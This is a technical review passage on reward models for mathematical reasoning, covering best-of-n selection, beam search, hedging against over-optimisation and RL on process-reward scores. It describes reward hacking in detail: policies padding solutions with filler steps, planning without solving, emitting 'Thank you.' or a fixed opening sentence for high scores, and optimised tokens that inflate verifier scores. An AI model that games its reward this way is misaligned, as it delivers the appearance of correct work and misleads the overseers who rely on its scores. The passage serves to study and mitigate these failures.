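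Reward variance measures how widely the reward model separates the scores of solutions that the policy is likely to write, and it affects how fast the policy learns. It is also easy to increase artificially. Multiplying the weights of a linear reward head by ten makes the variance a hundred times larger, while AUROC and every best-of-$n$ choice stay the same. With a fixed KL penalty coefficient $\beta$, this has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so the policy moves further towards whatever flawed solutions the reward model ranks highest.

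Better representations could help with all three, but only the first two require the reward model to rank solutions better. Even a combined measure may predict training results poorly. Shang and colleagues adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore errors that are harmless under their theory, and tested the adjusted measure with 13 reward models on general instructions. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4.

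## Choosing among samples and searching with a reward model

A reward model can improve a policy's answers without further training of the policy. The policy generates several solutions, or several candidates for the next step, and the reward model's scores determine which to keep. Best-of-$n$ uses the scores once, on finished solutions, so a single overrated solution can lead to a wrong answer. Weighted voting adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer, so a wrong answer must be both common and highly scored to win. Beam search uses the scores after every step, so underrating a sound solution can be as harmful as overrating a flawed one.

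### Best-of-n and voting

In an early example, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to solve GSM8K problems and trained a verifier of the same size to choose among its solutions. They stopped fine-tuning the solver after two epochs because further training made its solutions less varied, so 100 samples were less likely to include a correct one. The verifier's top choice from 100 solutions was correct slightly more often than a single answer from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell beyond 400 samples, which they attribute to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", though nobody designed those solutions to fool it.

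Voting reduces this risk. In reward-weighted voting, each solution $i$ votes for its final answer $a_i$ with a weight equal to its score $r_i$, and the winner is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} r_i .$$

In the cookie problem, the answer 6 gets a total score of 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, against 0.7 for 5 and 0.2 for 3. With many samples, an answer's total is proportional to the share of solutions that reach it times their average score. An answer that 0.1% of solutions reach can't beat one that 30% reach unless its average score is more than 300 times as high. Common mistakes are more dangerous. If 40% of solutions make the same error and 30% are right, the right answer wins only if its average score is more than a third higher. Voting therefore depends on the average scores of common answers, and hardly at all on the highest individual scores. It also needs short answers that a program can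 compare, so it doesn't work for proofs.

Cobbe and colleagues tried a compromise that takes a vote among only the highest-scoring solutions, with one vote each. It worked best with the top three to five of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. Rare solutions that the reward model overrates would produce this result. In the earlier worked example, about three of 3,200 samples have the flawed pattern, which is usually enough for best-of-$n$ to select one but far too few to win a vote among 30.

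### Beam search

Best-of-$n$ wastes effort on solutions that went wrong in the first line. Step-level beam search tries to drop them early:

1. The policy writes $K$ candidates for the first step.
2. The verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best $b$.
3. The policy writes $K/b$ continuations of each survivor, which again makes $K$ candidates.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until all $b$ surviving solutions are complete.

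Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this search with repeated sampling, in which the policy writes complete solutions independently and no verifier intervenes. They fine-tuned the base models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to write the solutions and built two types of verifier from the same models. The outcome-type verifier estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. They trained it on 50 solutions per GSM8K problem and 100 per MATH problem. They trained the other, a process reward model, on Math-Shepherd, a public set of step labels. They tested on problems from GSM8K and MATH-500.

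They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one completed solution is correct. Coverage equals accuracy only if something else, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct solution at the end, so it is an upper limit on accuracy when the user needs a single answer. They compared the two methods at the same number of completed solutions, kept $K/b$ at 8, and averaged the results of three runs.

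With one completed solution, search was well ahead of repeated sampling, by more than 20 points on GSM8K with the process reward model. Search improved with more solutions, but more slowly than repeated sampling did. With the process reward model, search had fallen behind on GSM8K by the time 16 solutions were completed, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points there and nearly 30 on MATH. With the outcome-type verifier, it trailed at 32 solutions by about 10 points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH, where repeated sampling had already overtaken it at four.

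Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of completed solutions also favours search, because search generates eight candidates for every step it keeps. With equal compute, repeated sampling would have had about eight attempts for each solution that search completed, so search's early lead would have been smaller and its later deficit larger.

Yu and colleagues also broke down the DeepSeekMath 7B results by difficulty. The table gives the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in points. For the last two rows, the training data excluded the level being tested.

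| MATH level | Outcome-type, 1 solution | Outcome-type, 32 solutions | Process, 1 solution | Process, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| 4, unseen in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
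| 5, unseen in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The deficit at 32 solutions grows with every level for the outcome-type verifier but peaks at level 4 for the process reward model. When a level is left out of training, the outcome-type verifier loses another 6 to 9 points and the process reward model only 1 or 2, so most of the evidence that unfamiliar problems increase the deficit comes from the outcome-type verifier.

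### How search loses a correct solution

Repeated sampling keeps every correct solution the policy generates, but beam search can discard one before it is finished. If beam search discards every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, it can't recover later. The remaining solutions also share early steps, so 32 completed solutions may all build on the same early mistake.

To find out how often this happened, Yu and colleagues examined searches with $b=8$ and $K=64$ that used the outcome-type verifier. They had the policy finish each partial solution 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and counted the partial solution as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. This label is generous, since a lucky guess also counts. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the policy produced valid candidates at some step and the search discarded them all. In the rest, the policy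 produced no valid candidate at some step.

When the number of candidates at the first step was increased to as many as 256, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the verifier's success at keeping one improved only slightly, levelled off or fell. Keeping 16 candidates instead of fewer narrowed the gap to a perfect selector but didn't close it.

Small risks at each step add up over a long solution. If a search has a 98% chance of keeping a valid candidate at each step, it still has one after ten steps 82% of the time and after thirty steps 55% of the time. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyses this compounding formally, with a theorem that separates the risk that the policy generates no viable candidate from the risk that the verifier selects a bad one. A wider search reduces the first risk but can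 increase the second, because it also adds unviable candidates that might receive high scores.

Search fails more often on hard problems partly because fewer of the candidates are valid. Suppose the verifier misses each valid candidate half the time, independently of the others. If eight of the 64 candidates are valid, it misses all of them 0.4% of the time, but if only one is valid, it misses that one half the time. Consistent with this, most of the failures that Yu and colleagues recorded happened at steps with few valid candidates. Search is therefore least reliable on the problems it was meant to help with, where repeated sampling is most wasteful.

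Best-of-$n$ and beam search are also sensitive to different grading errors. If a reward model misses half of the correct solutions in best-of-$n$, a larger sample compensates. In beam search, a low score for an unusual but sound first step can make the search discard every path to the answer.

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of relying less on the verifier. One chose survivors at random, favouring those with higher scores. This kept a valid candidate more often than strict ranking did in every setting, by up to 2 points on GSM8K, 6 on MATH and 12 on the unseen levels. On MATH the best result came from the highest temperature, 10, which makes selection almost uniform. The verifier's scores estimate a probability, so they lie roughly between 0 and 1, and at that temperature a candidate with the highest possible score is only about 10% more likely to be chosen than one with the lowest. Nearly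 random selection presumably did better than strict ranking because it kept a more varied set of partial solutions. The experiment measured the success of single selection steps, not of whole searches, so it doesn't show that search would do better with no verifier.

The other method completed each partial solution once and had the same verifier score the completed version. It worked best when this score entirely replaced the partial solution's score, with gains of about 2 to 6 points. The verifier seems to score finished solutions more accurately than unfinished ones. Other work tries to correct the step scores using features inside the reward model.

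### Hedging against the reward model

If accuracy rises and then falls, a developer could try to stop at the peak. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out when there is a peak and how to find it. Let $u$ again be the percentile of a solution's score and $Q(u)$ the true quality of solutions at that percentile. Setting the derivative of best-of-$n$'s expected quality with respect to $n$ to zero gives

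$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0 .$$

The factor $1+n\ln u$ is positive above the percentile $e^{-1/n}$ and negative below it. Increasing $n$ therefore shifts weight from solutions below that percentile to solutions above it. At the peak, the gain and the loss from this shift cancel. In the earlier worked example, the peak is at about $n=16$, where this percentile is the 94th.

According to Khalaf and colleagues, the effect of more selection depends on whether true quality rises or falls with the score at the bottom and top of the scale. If quality rises at the bottom but falls at the top, more selection first helps and then hurts. If it falls at the bottom but rises at the top, more selection first hurts and then helps. If it rises at both ends, selection always helps, and if it falls at both ends, selection always hurts. Since $n$ can't be less than 1, accuracy falls from the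 start if the formula puts the peak below 1.

Their theorem that there is at most one turning point for any bounded true reward is too strong. Suppose solutions are correct in the bottom half of the scale, wrong from there to the 99th percentile, correct from there to the 99.99th, and wrong above that. Best-of-$n$ is then correct with probability $0.5^n + 0.9999^n - 0.99^n$, which is 51% at $n=1$, 10% at $n=10$, 90% at $n=1{,}000$ and almost zero at $n=100{,}000$. The conclusion holds if $Q$ has at most one turning point, as it does when only the top of the scale is unreliable.

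Their method, HedgeTune, needs a set of solutions with both proxy scores and true rewards. It converts the scores to percentiles and solves for the setting at which further selection stops helping. In mathematics, problems with known answers could supply the true rewards. HedgeTune can tune three methods:

- Best-of-$n$, where it chooses $n$.
- Soft best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ solutions and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. At $\lambda=0$ the choice is random, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-$n$.
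- Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples with an adjustable average and keeps the best. If scores are uniform, its output distribution is very close to the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with a divergence at most 0.007 larger for the same expected score.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and made the true reward fall as the proxy score rose within the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-$n$ with a tuned $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$. In a second test, on general instructions, they trained small proxy reward models on the judgements of a larger one. Over-optimisation appeared in some runs, and tuning made it possible to stop at the peak true reward or, with soft best-of-$n$, to stay there as $n$ grew. When a proxy disagreed with the true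 reward throughout, the best setting was one that ignored the proxy.

Khalaf and colleagues report in a conference presentation that hedging also reduced reward hacking on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, including MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hedging helped even when the proxy was a reward model with 8 billion parameters, so over-optimisation in sampling isn't confined to tiny proxies.

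Hedging limits how far selection can exploit the reward model's errors but doesn't correct them. Using a single setting for all problems is also a compromise, because the best $n$ depends on difficulty. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several generators and reward models, using a small set of checked samples to set the weight of each. The combination kept improving with more samples and beat best-of-$n$ with various single reward models. How much such a combination helps depends on how correlated its members' errors are.

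### Stronger verifiers

*AgentV-RL* (2026) helps show whether better verifiers remove the turning point. It compares best-of-$n$ accuracy for the newer Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and an older process reward model, which was trained on Math-Shepherd labels like the one in the beam search experiments. Gaokao2023 contains problems from China's university entrance examination, and AIME24 is a set of 30 competition problems.

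| Benchmark | Older model, $n=32$ / 64 / 128 | Newer model, $n=32$ / 64 / 128 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 66.6 / 66.6 / 66.6 | 65.2 / 69.4 / 70.2 |
| GSM8K | 90.0 / 89.2 / 89.6 | 94.5 / 94.7 / 95.4 |
| Gaokao2023 | 43.1 / 41.4 / 39.3 | 50.9 / 51.4 / 54.3 |
| AIME24 | 30.0 / 36.7 / 30.0 | 43.3 / 43.3 / 46.7 |

The newer model never loses accuracy as $n$ grows, while the older one gains nothing between 32 and 128 on any benchmark and loses almost 4 points on Gaokao2023. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be noise, and on AIME24 one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. On MATH-500 the older model is slightly ahead at $n=32$ and clearly behind at $n=128$, so ranking verifiers at one sample size can give the wrong order at a larger one. Averages over sample sizes can't show whether accuracy peaks as $n$ grows. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State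 Propagation* (2026) reports 74.4% for its own method and 74.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, averaged over $n$ from 8 to 128 and six generators.

The 2021 verifier kept improving up to 400 samples, so a rise up to $n=128$ doesn't show that the turning point has gone. But in the experiments by Yano and colleagues, average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples, so its peak has moved well beyond 400 in at least some settings. Over-optimisation still occurs on individual problems.

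The evidence on beam search is less conclusive, because Yu and colleagues didn't test larger verifiers or more training data. They also note that the Math-Shepherd labels were noisy and sometimes missing, which may explain why their process reward model did worse than the outcome-type verifier. A better verifier could help a lot, because its gains also compound across steps. Cutting the chance of losing every valid candidate from 2% to 0.2% per step would raise the chance of still having one after thirty steps from 55% to 94%.

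## Reinforcement learning on step-by-step scores

Beam search uses a process reward model's scores to decide which steps to keep. Reinforcement learning uses the same scores as rewards and combines them into a single quantity to maximise, called the return. By default, the return from any point in a solution is the sum of the rewards from there to the end. Training can therefore fail in two ways. The reward model can score a wrong or useless step too highly, which a more accurate reward model would fix. The formula that combines the scores can also give a worse solution a higher return than a better one, even when the scores are reasonable, and a more accurate reward model would not fix this.

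### Filler steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, ran into both failures with models that are now long out of date. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and rewarded it for correct answers and for individual steps. Leaving out the KL penalty, a solution with $K$ steps earned

$$5z + \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k ,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $r_k$ is the process reward model's score for step $k$, between 0 and 1. Six well-scored steps could thus be worth more than a correct answer.

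Rewarding correct answers alone raised accuracy on the MATH test problems from 24.9% to 30.6%. With step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, because the policy had learned to write more steps. In one sample, it answered a question about the tenth term of a sequence with lines such as "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9 without doing any mathematics. It then added steps consisting of one word or an emoji. These scored only 0.1 to 0.2 each, but the return was the sum of the step scores, and it reached 146.42. The scores for the empty headings were far too high, while those for the emoji were about right and increased the return only because they were summed.

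Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

A good step now earns nothing and a bad one costs something, so extra steps can never raise the total. The other repair, Delta, pays the difference between neighbouring scores:

$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1\\ r_{K-1} & k = K-1\\ 0 & k = K\end{cases}$$

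When the step rewards are summed from step $k$ onwards, every score cancels except $r_k$. Each step before the last gets credit for its own score and for the correctness of the answer, and the scores of later steps can't add to that. The last step gets credit only for correctness.

Suppose a solution has four sound steps, each scored 0.9, and the policy can pad it with twenty filler steps, each scored 0.2. Leaving out the reward for correctness, the returns are:

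| Return | Four sound steps | Same four plus twenty filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Clip with $\eta = 0.5$ | 0 | −6.0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores more than doubles the return for the padded solution, even though the reward model scored every filler step low. The minimum and Clip lower the return when padding is added, and Delta leaves it unchanged. Averaging would also lower it, from 0.9 to about 0.32, but a policy can raise its average by repeating a step that scores well. Gao, Xu and colleagues found that repeating a solution's last sentence enough times produced a higher reward than the original solution, both when they normalised by length and when they subtracted a fixed penalty per step.

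The table gives accuracy on MATH, with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) and with random sampling:

| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correctness only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correctness + outcome reward model | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correctness + step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Correctness + normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
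| Correctness + Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correctness + Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correctness + Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The outcome reward model made no difference, presumably because it estimates something the answer check already measures. Normalising the step scores only delayed the decline, and accuracy had still fallen to 29.7% after two epochs. Clip and Delta prevented the decline, but the combination beat correctness alone by only about one point, which is close to the noise on a test of 5,000 problems. It helped most of the six models tested, so the gain is probably real but small.

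### Taking the minimum

When a process reward model chooses among finished solutions, developers often score each solution by its worst step, because one wrong step can ruin an argument. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, point out that training on the sum optimises something different. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

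$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_K) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w.\end{cases}$$

Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, because they led to it, and steps after it get nothing. To implement this without rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight before summing as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

At a low temperature $T$, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. The paper uses $T=0.1$, which gives 0.9 and 0.2 for the two solutions above, the same values as the exact minimum.

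They trained their own process reward model on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, and it did about as well as the best open models on standard tests of error detection. They then trained three base models on about 8,000 MATH problems with step scores only, with correctness only, or with both. In the combined runs, only about 800 of the problems had an answer key. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks:

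| Base model | Before training | Step scores only | Correctness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as checked answers, and runs that used step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. Two details make the results less impressive. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which favours a method whose accuracy rises and then collapses. Also, combining step scores with checked answers gave a 5-point lead over checked answers alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems, where the combination scored 82.5% against 60.0%. On the other two base models, the lead was 3.8 and 2.7 points.

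The training curves show more about hacking than the final scores do. When the step scores were summed, training collapsed at training step 25, even with correctness rewards included, and by step 80 average accuracy had dropped to around 30%, well below that of the untrained model. When the minimum was used with step scores only, training went well until step 270. After that, the reward from the process reward model kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same thing eventually happened in every run that relied on step scores alone.

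Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking:

- The policy plans but never solves. Asked to compute $1/\cos^2 10^\circ + 1/\sin^2 20^\circ + 1/\sin^2 40^\circ$, it wrote seven steps about which identities to apply and never put in a number. This happened under the sum, because planning steps scored higher than working steps. In a typical flawed solution, training on the sum made the planning more likely and the flawed working less likely.
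- The policy writes everything as one step. This came from a baseline, the average reward that the algorithm subtracts to get advantages, which penalised solutions with many steps. Since a blank line marked the end of a step, the policy simply stopped writing blank lines.
- The policy doesn't attempt the problem. It wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all, and the reward model scored these highly. This was how runs on step scores alone ended.

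The first two are faults in how the algorithm combined the scores, and changing the algorithm fixed them. Empty answers persisted when the algorithm used the minimum score, and only adding some correctness rewards prevented them.

Adding correctness rewards did not rule out collapse either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that combined both rewards, training broke down at step 365, within five updates of the first warning signs. The cause was a batch of long, highly repetitive solutions that the answer check accepted. Treating solutions as wrong when a detector flagged them as repetitive didn't help much, because the policy switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the detector missed.

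### High scores with almost no correct answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested what two widely used families of process reward model respond to. They started with edits to existing solutions. Some edits changed only the wording, so the score should have stayed the same. Others broke the link between question and solution or inserted an unfounded assumption, so the score should have dropped. The table shows the average change in score for two models with 7 billion parameters:

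| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models were rightly insensitive to changes of style, but they also failed to detect many changes that mattered. Replacing the question with an unrelated one lowered the average score by at most a third of the scale. It isn't clear which model is worse at detecting this swap. According to the paper's text, Skywork reliably detects it and Qwen mostly doesn't, but that is hard to reconcile with the averages in the paper's table.

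Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. They used the last step's score for the Skywork reward model, which estimates the chance of eventual success, and the lowest step score for the Qwen reward model, which looks for the first error.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got above 3–4%. The policy produced elaborate but wrong solutions. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had come to give the same output for every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

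To see what Skywork had been rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems from AIME 2025 without changing the mathematics. If the higher scores came from better reasoning, rewording should not lower them. The untrained policy's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained policy's averaged 0.641, but the trained policy's average fell to 0.472 after rewording. Changing the style therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

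That figure is approximate because rewording slightly lowers the scores of even ordinary solutions, by 0.02 on average in the earlier test of the larger Skywork model, so a little of the drop may be unrelated to training. The other 57% should not count as better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems hardly changed. It shows only that rewording doesn't remove everything the policy learned to exploit, which perhaps includes the structure of the solutions or the number of steps.

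Tiwari and colleagues also found that adding 100 optimised tokens to flawed solutions raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but barely affected the 7-billion-parameter version and failed against Qwen.

The training experiment was close to a worst case. An accuracy of 3–4% on the 30 AIME problems means solving about one, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy rarely solves any. If nearly all the sampled solutions are wrong, the reward model has almost no correct ones to reward, and the policy can raise its reward only by writing wrong solutions that score better. With stronger policies and easier problems, Cheng and colleagues got gains of 7 to 10 points from step scores before the hacking started. The AIME result shows that ordinary training will find a reward model's weaknesses without anyone designing an attack, but not how soon that happens when the policy can solve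 the problems.

Hard problems also seem to make reward models less reliable. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) multiplied together the step scores for each solution and compared the result with whether the answer was correct. The two agreed reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder sets, where many correct solutions got low scores.

### Why the minimum did not prevent collapse

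Using the minimum step score as the reward stops a policy from increasing its reward by adding steps, but the policy can still increase it by removing them, because an extra step can lower the minimum and never raise it. If each step of a genuine ten-step solution independently has a 95% chance of a high score, all ten score highly only about 60% of the time. A single sentence that makes no mathematical claim has almost no risk of a low score. In the earlier example, such a sentence scores 1.0 and beats the four sound steps, whose minimum is 0.9.

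This also explains why Qwen was robust to the added tokens but still failed in training. Adding text to a flawed solution leaves the flawed step in place, so the minimum step score stays low. During training, however, a policy can drop the flawed step along with the rest of the solution.

Whether the score of 1.0 was wrong depends on what the score is meant to measure. "Let's solve this problem step by step" contains no error, so a model trained to find errors should give it a high score. The mistake was to use the absence of errors as the whole reward. A score for progress towards the answer would have been low here, although the policy also exploited Skywork's score, which is meant to reflect the chance of success. Changing the aggregation could not have fixed the Skywork run, because Tiwari and colleagues used only the last score, which makes that run the clearest example of a failure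 caused by the scoring alone.

Cheng and colleagues attribute empty answers to the fact that process reward models process text from left to right. Each step's score depends only on that step and the text before it, so the score for "Thank you" can't reflect that nothing follows. They regard this as unavoidable with current designs and suggest reward models that write out an assessment instead. A simpler fix might be to also score a marker at the end of the solution. That score could then reflect that the solution had stopped, although the model's training data would need to include solutions that stop too early.

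The training data probably also contribute to ordinary misjudgements. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that in the human-labelled data many of these models learn from, 73% of steps are correct but only 14% of whole solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution wrong. A model trained on single steps is therefore trained mostly on positive examples. On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of wrong ones, so a policy trained against it could be rewarded for many wrong steps.

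### Giving correctness priority

If the answers are known, the simplest protection is to prevent step scores from outweighing correctness. *H²R* (2026) does this with a hard gate, which gives no reward to a solution with a wrong answer, however good its reasoning looks. Without the gate, 34.2% of incorrect responses got high process scores. Accuracy was 45.7% with the gate, 41.3% with a softer version and 39.1% without one. These three accuracies are all multiples of 1/46, which suggests a test of only about 46 problems, so the gate's advantage may be only two or three problems.

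A hard gate also discards whatever the step scores could say about wrong solutions. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep some of it. Within each group of samples, they subtract the average process score of the wrong solutions from each wrong solution's score. In one problem, the policy had to maximise

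$$\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

over positive numbers. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, when the true maximum is $(1+\sqrt5)/4 \approx 0.81$. The argument was tidy and its process score was 0.736. Since the wrong solutions to that problem averaged 0.643, this one kept a bonus of only 0.093.

The subtraction changes the expected update, although Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe it as only reducing noise. Adding a constant bonus to every wrong solution pushes the policy towards wrong solutions in general, and the subtraction removes that push, which is probably why the method helps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the method reached 74.9% accuracy on MATH-500, against 69.7% for training on correctness alone with twice as many samples per problem. A wrong solution can still gain by scoring better than other wrong ones, so when all the samples fail, the policy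 is again training on the process reward model alone.

VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, uses a process reward model's step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, correctness decides the update. They report average accuracy gains of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, with less reward hacking than when they trained on the minimum or product of the step scores. Groups with only wrong answers are common, though. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 42% of MATH problems and on 79% of a harder set.

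VeriGate then credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, and standardises these sums within the group. A trick that raises every sum in the group by the same amount therefore doesn't change the advantages. Standardising doesn't protect against padding, though, because padding raises the sums only in the padded solution. In the filler example, the first step of the padded solution would get 7.6, compared with 3.6 for the same step in the unpadded one. If both solutions were in a group of failures, the update would favour the padded one.

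### Potential-based shaping

A more principled way to protect correctness is an old result in reinforcement learning. Potential-based shaping assigns a number, the potential $\Phi$, to every partial solution and pays the policy for increases in it. If $s_t$ is the partial solution after $t$ steps and there is no discounting, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\big[\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})\big] = \Phi(s_K)-\Phi(s_0).$$

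All solutions to a problem start from the same state $s_0$. If all finished solutions also have the same potential, for example zero, they all get the same total bonus. The shaping can then change how quickly the policy learns but not which solutions are best.

Scores from a process reward model don't usually have this form. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, convert them by subtracting each solution's own average score from every step:

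$$r'_t = r_t - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

These rewards always add up to zero, so a solution's total reward equals its reward for correctness. In the padded solution, the average is 0.317, so each sound step gets about +0.58 and each filler step about −0.12. The algorithm can still use the scores to decide which parts of a solution to credit, but no pattern of scores can give a wrong solution a higher total reward than a right one.

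Forbes and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policies unchanged if there is no discounting and the policy also gets a verifiable reward. Without a verifiable reward, every solution has a total of zero, so no policy is better than another. The proof is only about the best policy, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find it, and errors in the answer check can still change which policy is best. Another of their methods adjusts rewards only where needed, raising the totals of correct solutions or lowering those of wrong ones until the correct ones score higher.

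They checked the methods without training a policy, using about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions, with each line labelled +1 or −1. When the raw labels were added to the correctness reward, 3.2% of the solutions were wrong but had the highest total for their question. The figure was 13.5% with Delta and zero with both new methods.

The result for Delta looks worse than it is. Under Delta, the step rewards add up to the score of the first step, so many solutions tie, and a wrong solution with a good first line ranks first whenever no correct solution to the same question has one. But in this test the first line could shift the total by 2 points, and a correct answer added only 1. In the original experiments by Gao, Xu and colleagues, a correct answer was worth 5 and the first step at most 1, so every correct solution beat every wrong one. Clip doesn't guarantee this, because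 its penalties can add up without limit. With $\eta=0.5$ and twenty filler steps, even a correct answer would total $5-6=-1$, less than an empty wrong answer with no penalties.

### Conditional reward models

Without an answer key, a reward model has to supply the measure of correctness too. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a conditional reward model, which estimates for each step the probability $h(t)$ that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong there, given that it had not gone wrong before. The probability that it is still on track after $t$ steps is then

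$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big),$$

and the reward for a step is $r_t=\log(1-h(t))$. The rewards for a whole solution add up to $\log S(K)$, the logarithm of the model's estimate that the final answer is right. Training pushes $S(K)$ up for solutions with correct answers and down for the others, and also teaches the model to locate the step where a wrong solution failed.

This ties the step scores to a single probability, so they can't add up to more than the model's score for the whole solution. Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with $\Phi=\log S$, and cite its guarantee that the best policy stays the same. But the guarantee requires the final potential to be equal for all finished solutions, and here it is $\log S(K)$, which differs between solutions. If there is also a correctness reward, the total is that reward plus $\log S(K)$, so a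 wrong solution scored too high could in principle receive a higher total than a correct one scored too low. Without a correctness reward, the policy is just maximising a learned outcome score.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on six benchmarks. PQM is a process reward model that learns to rank steps against each other. The last column shows the average over all six benchmarks.

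| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 71.6 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 13.3 | 36.6 |
| PURE, step scores only | 76.0 | 26.6 | 42.2 |
| Conditional reward model | 77.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| Correctness only | 76.2 | 30.0 | 43.7 |
| PURE + correctness | 82.4 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| Conditional reward model + correctness | 80.4 | 33.3 | 49.7 |

The conditional reward model beat correctness rewards alone without using any answers during the policy's training, although it needed labelled solutions for its own training. Some of the lead is luck, since its AIME24 score dropped by 10 points when correctness rewards were added, a difference of three problems out of 30.

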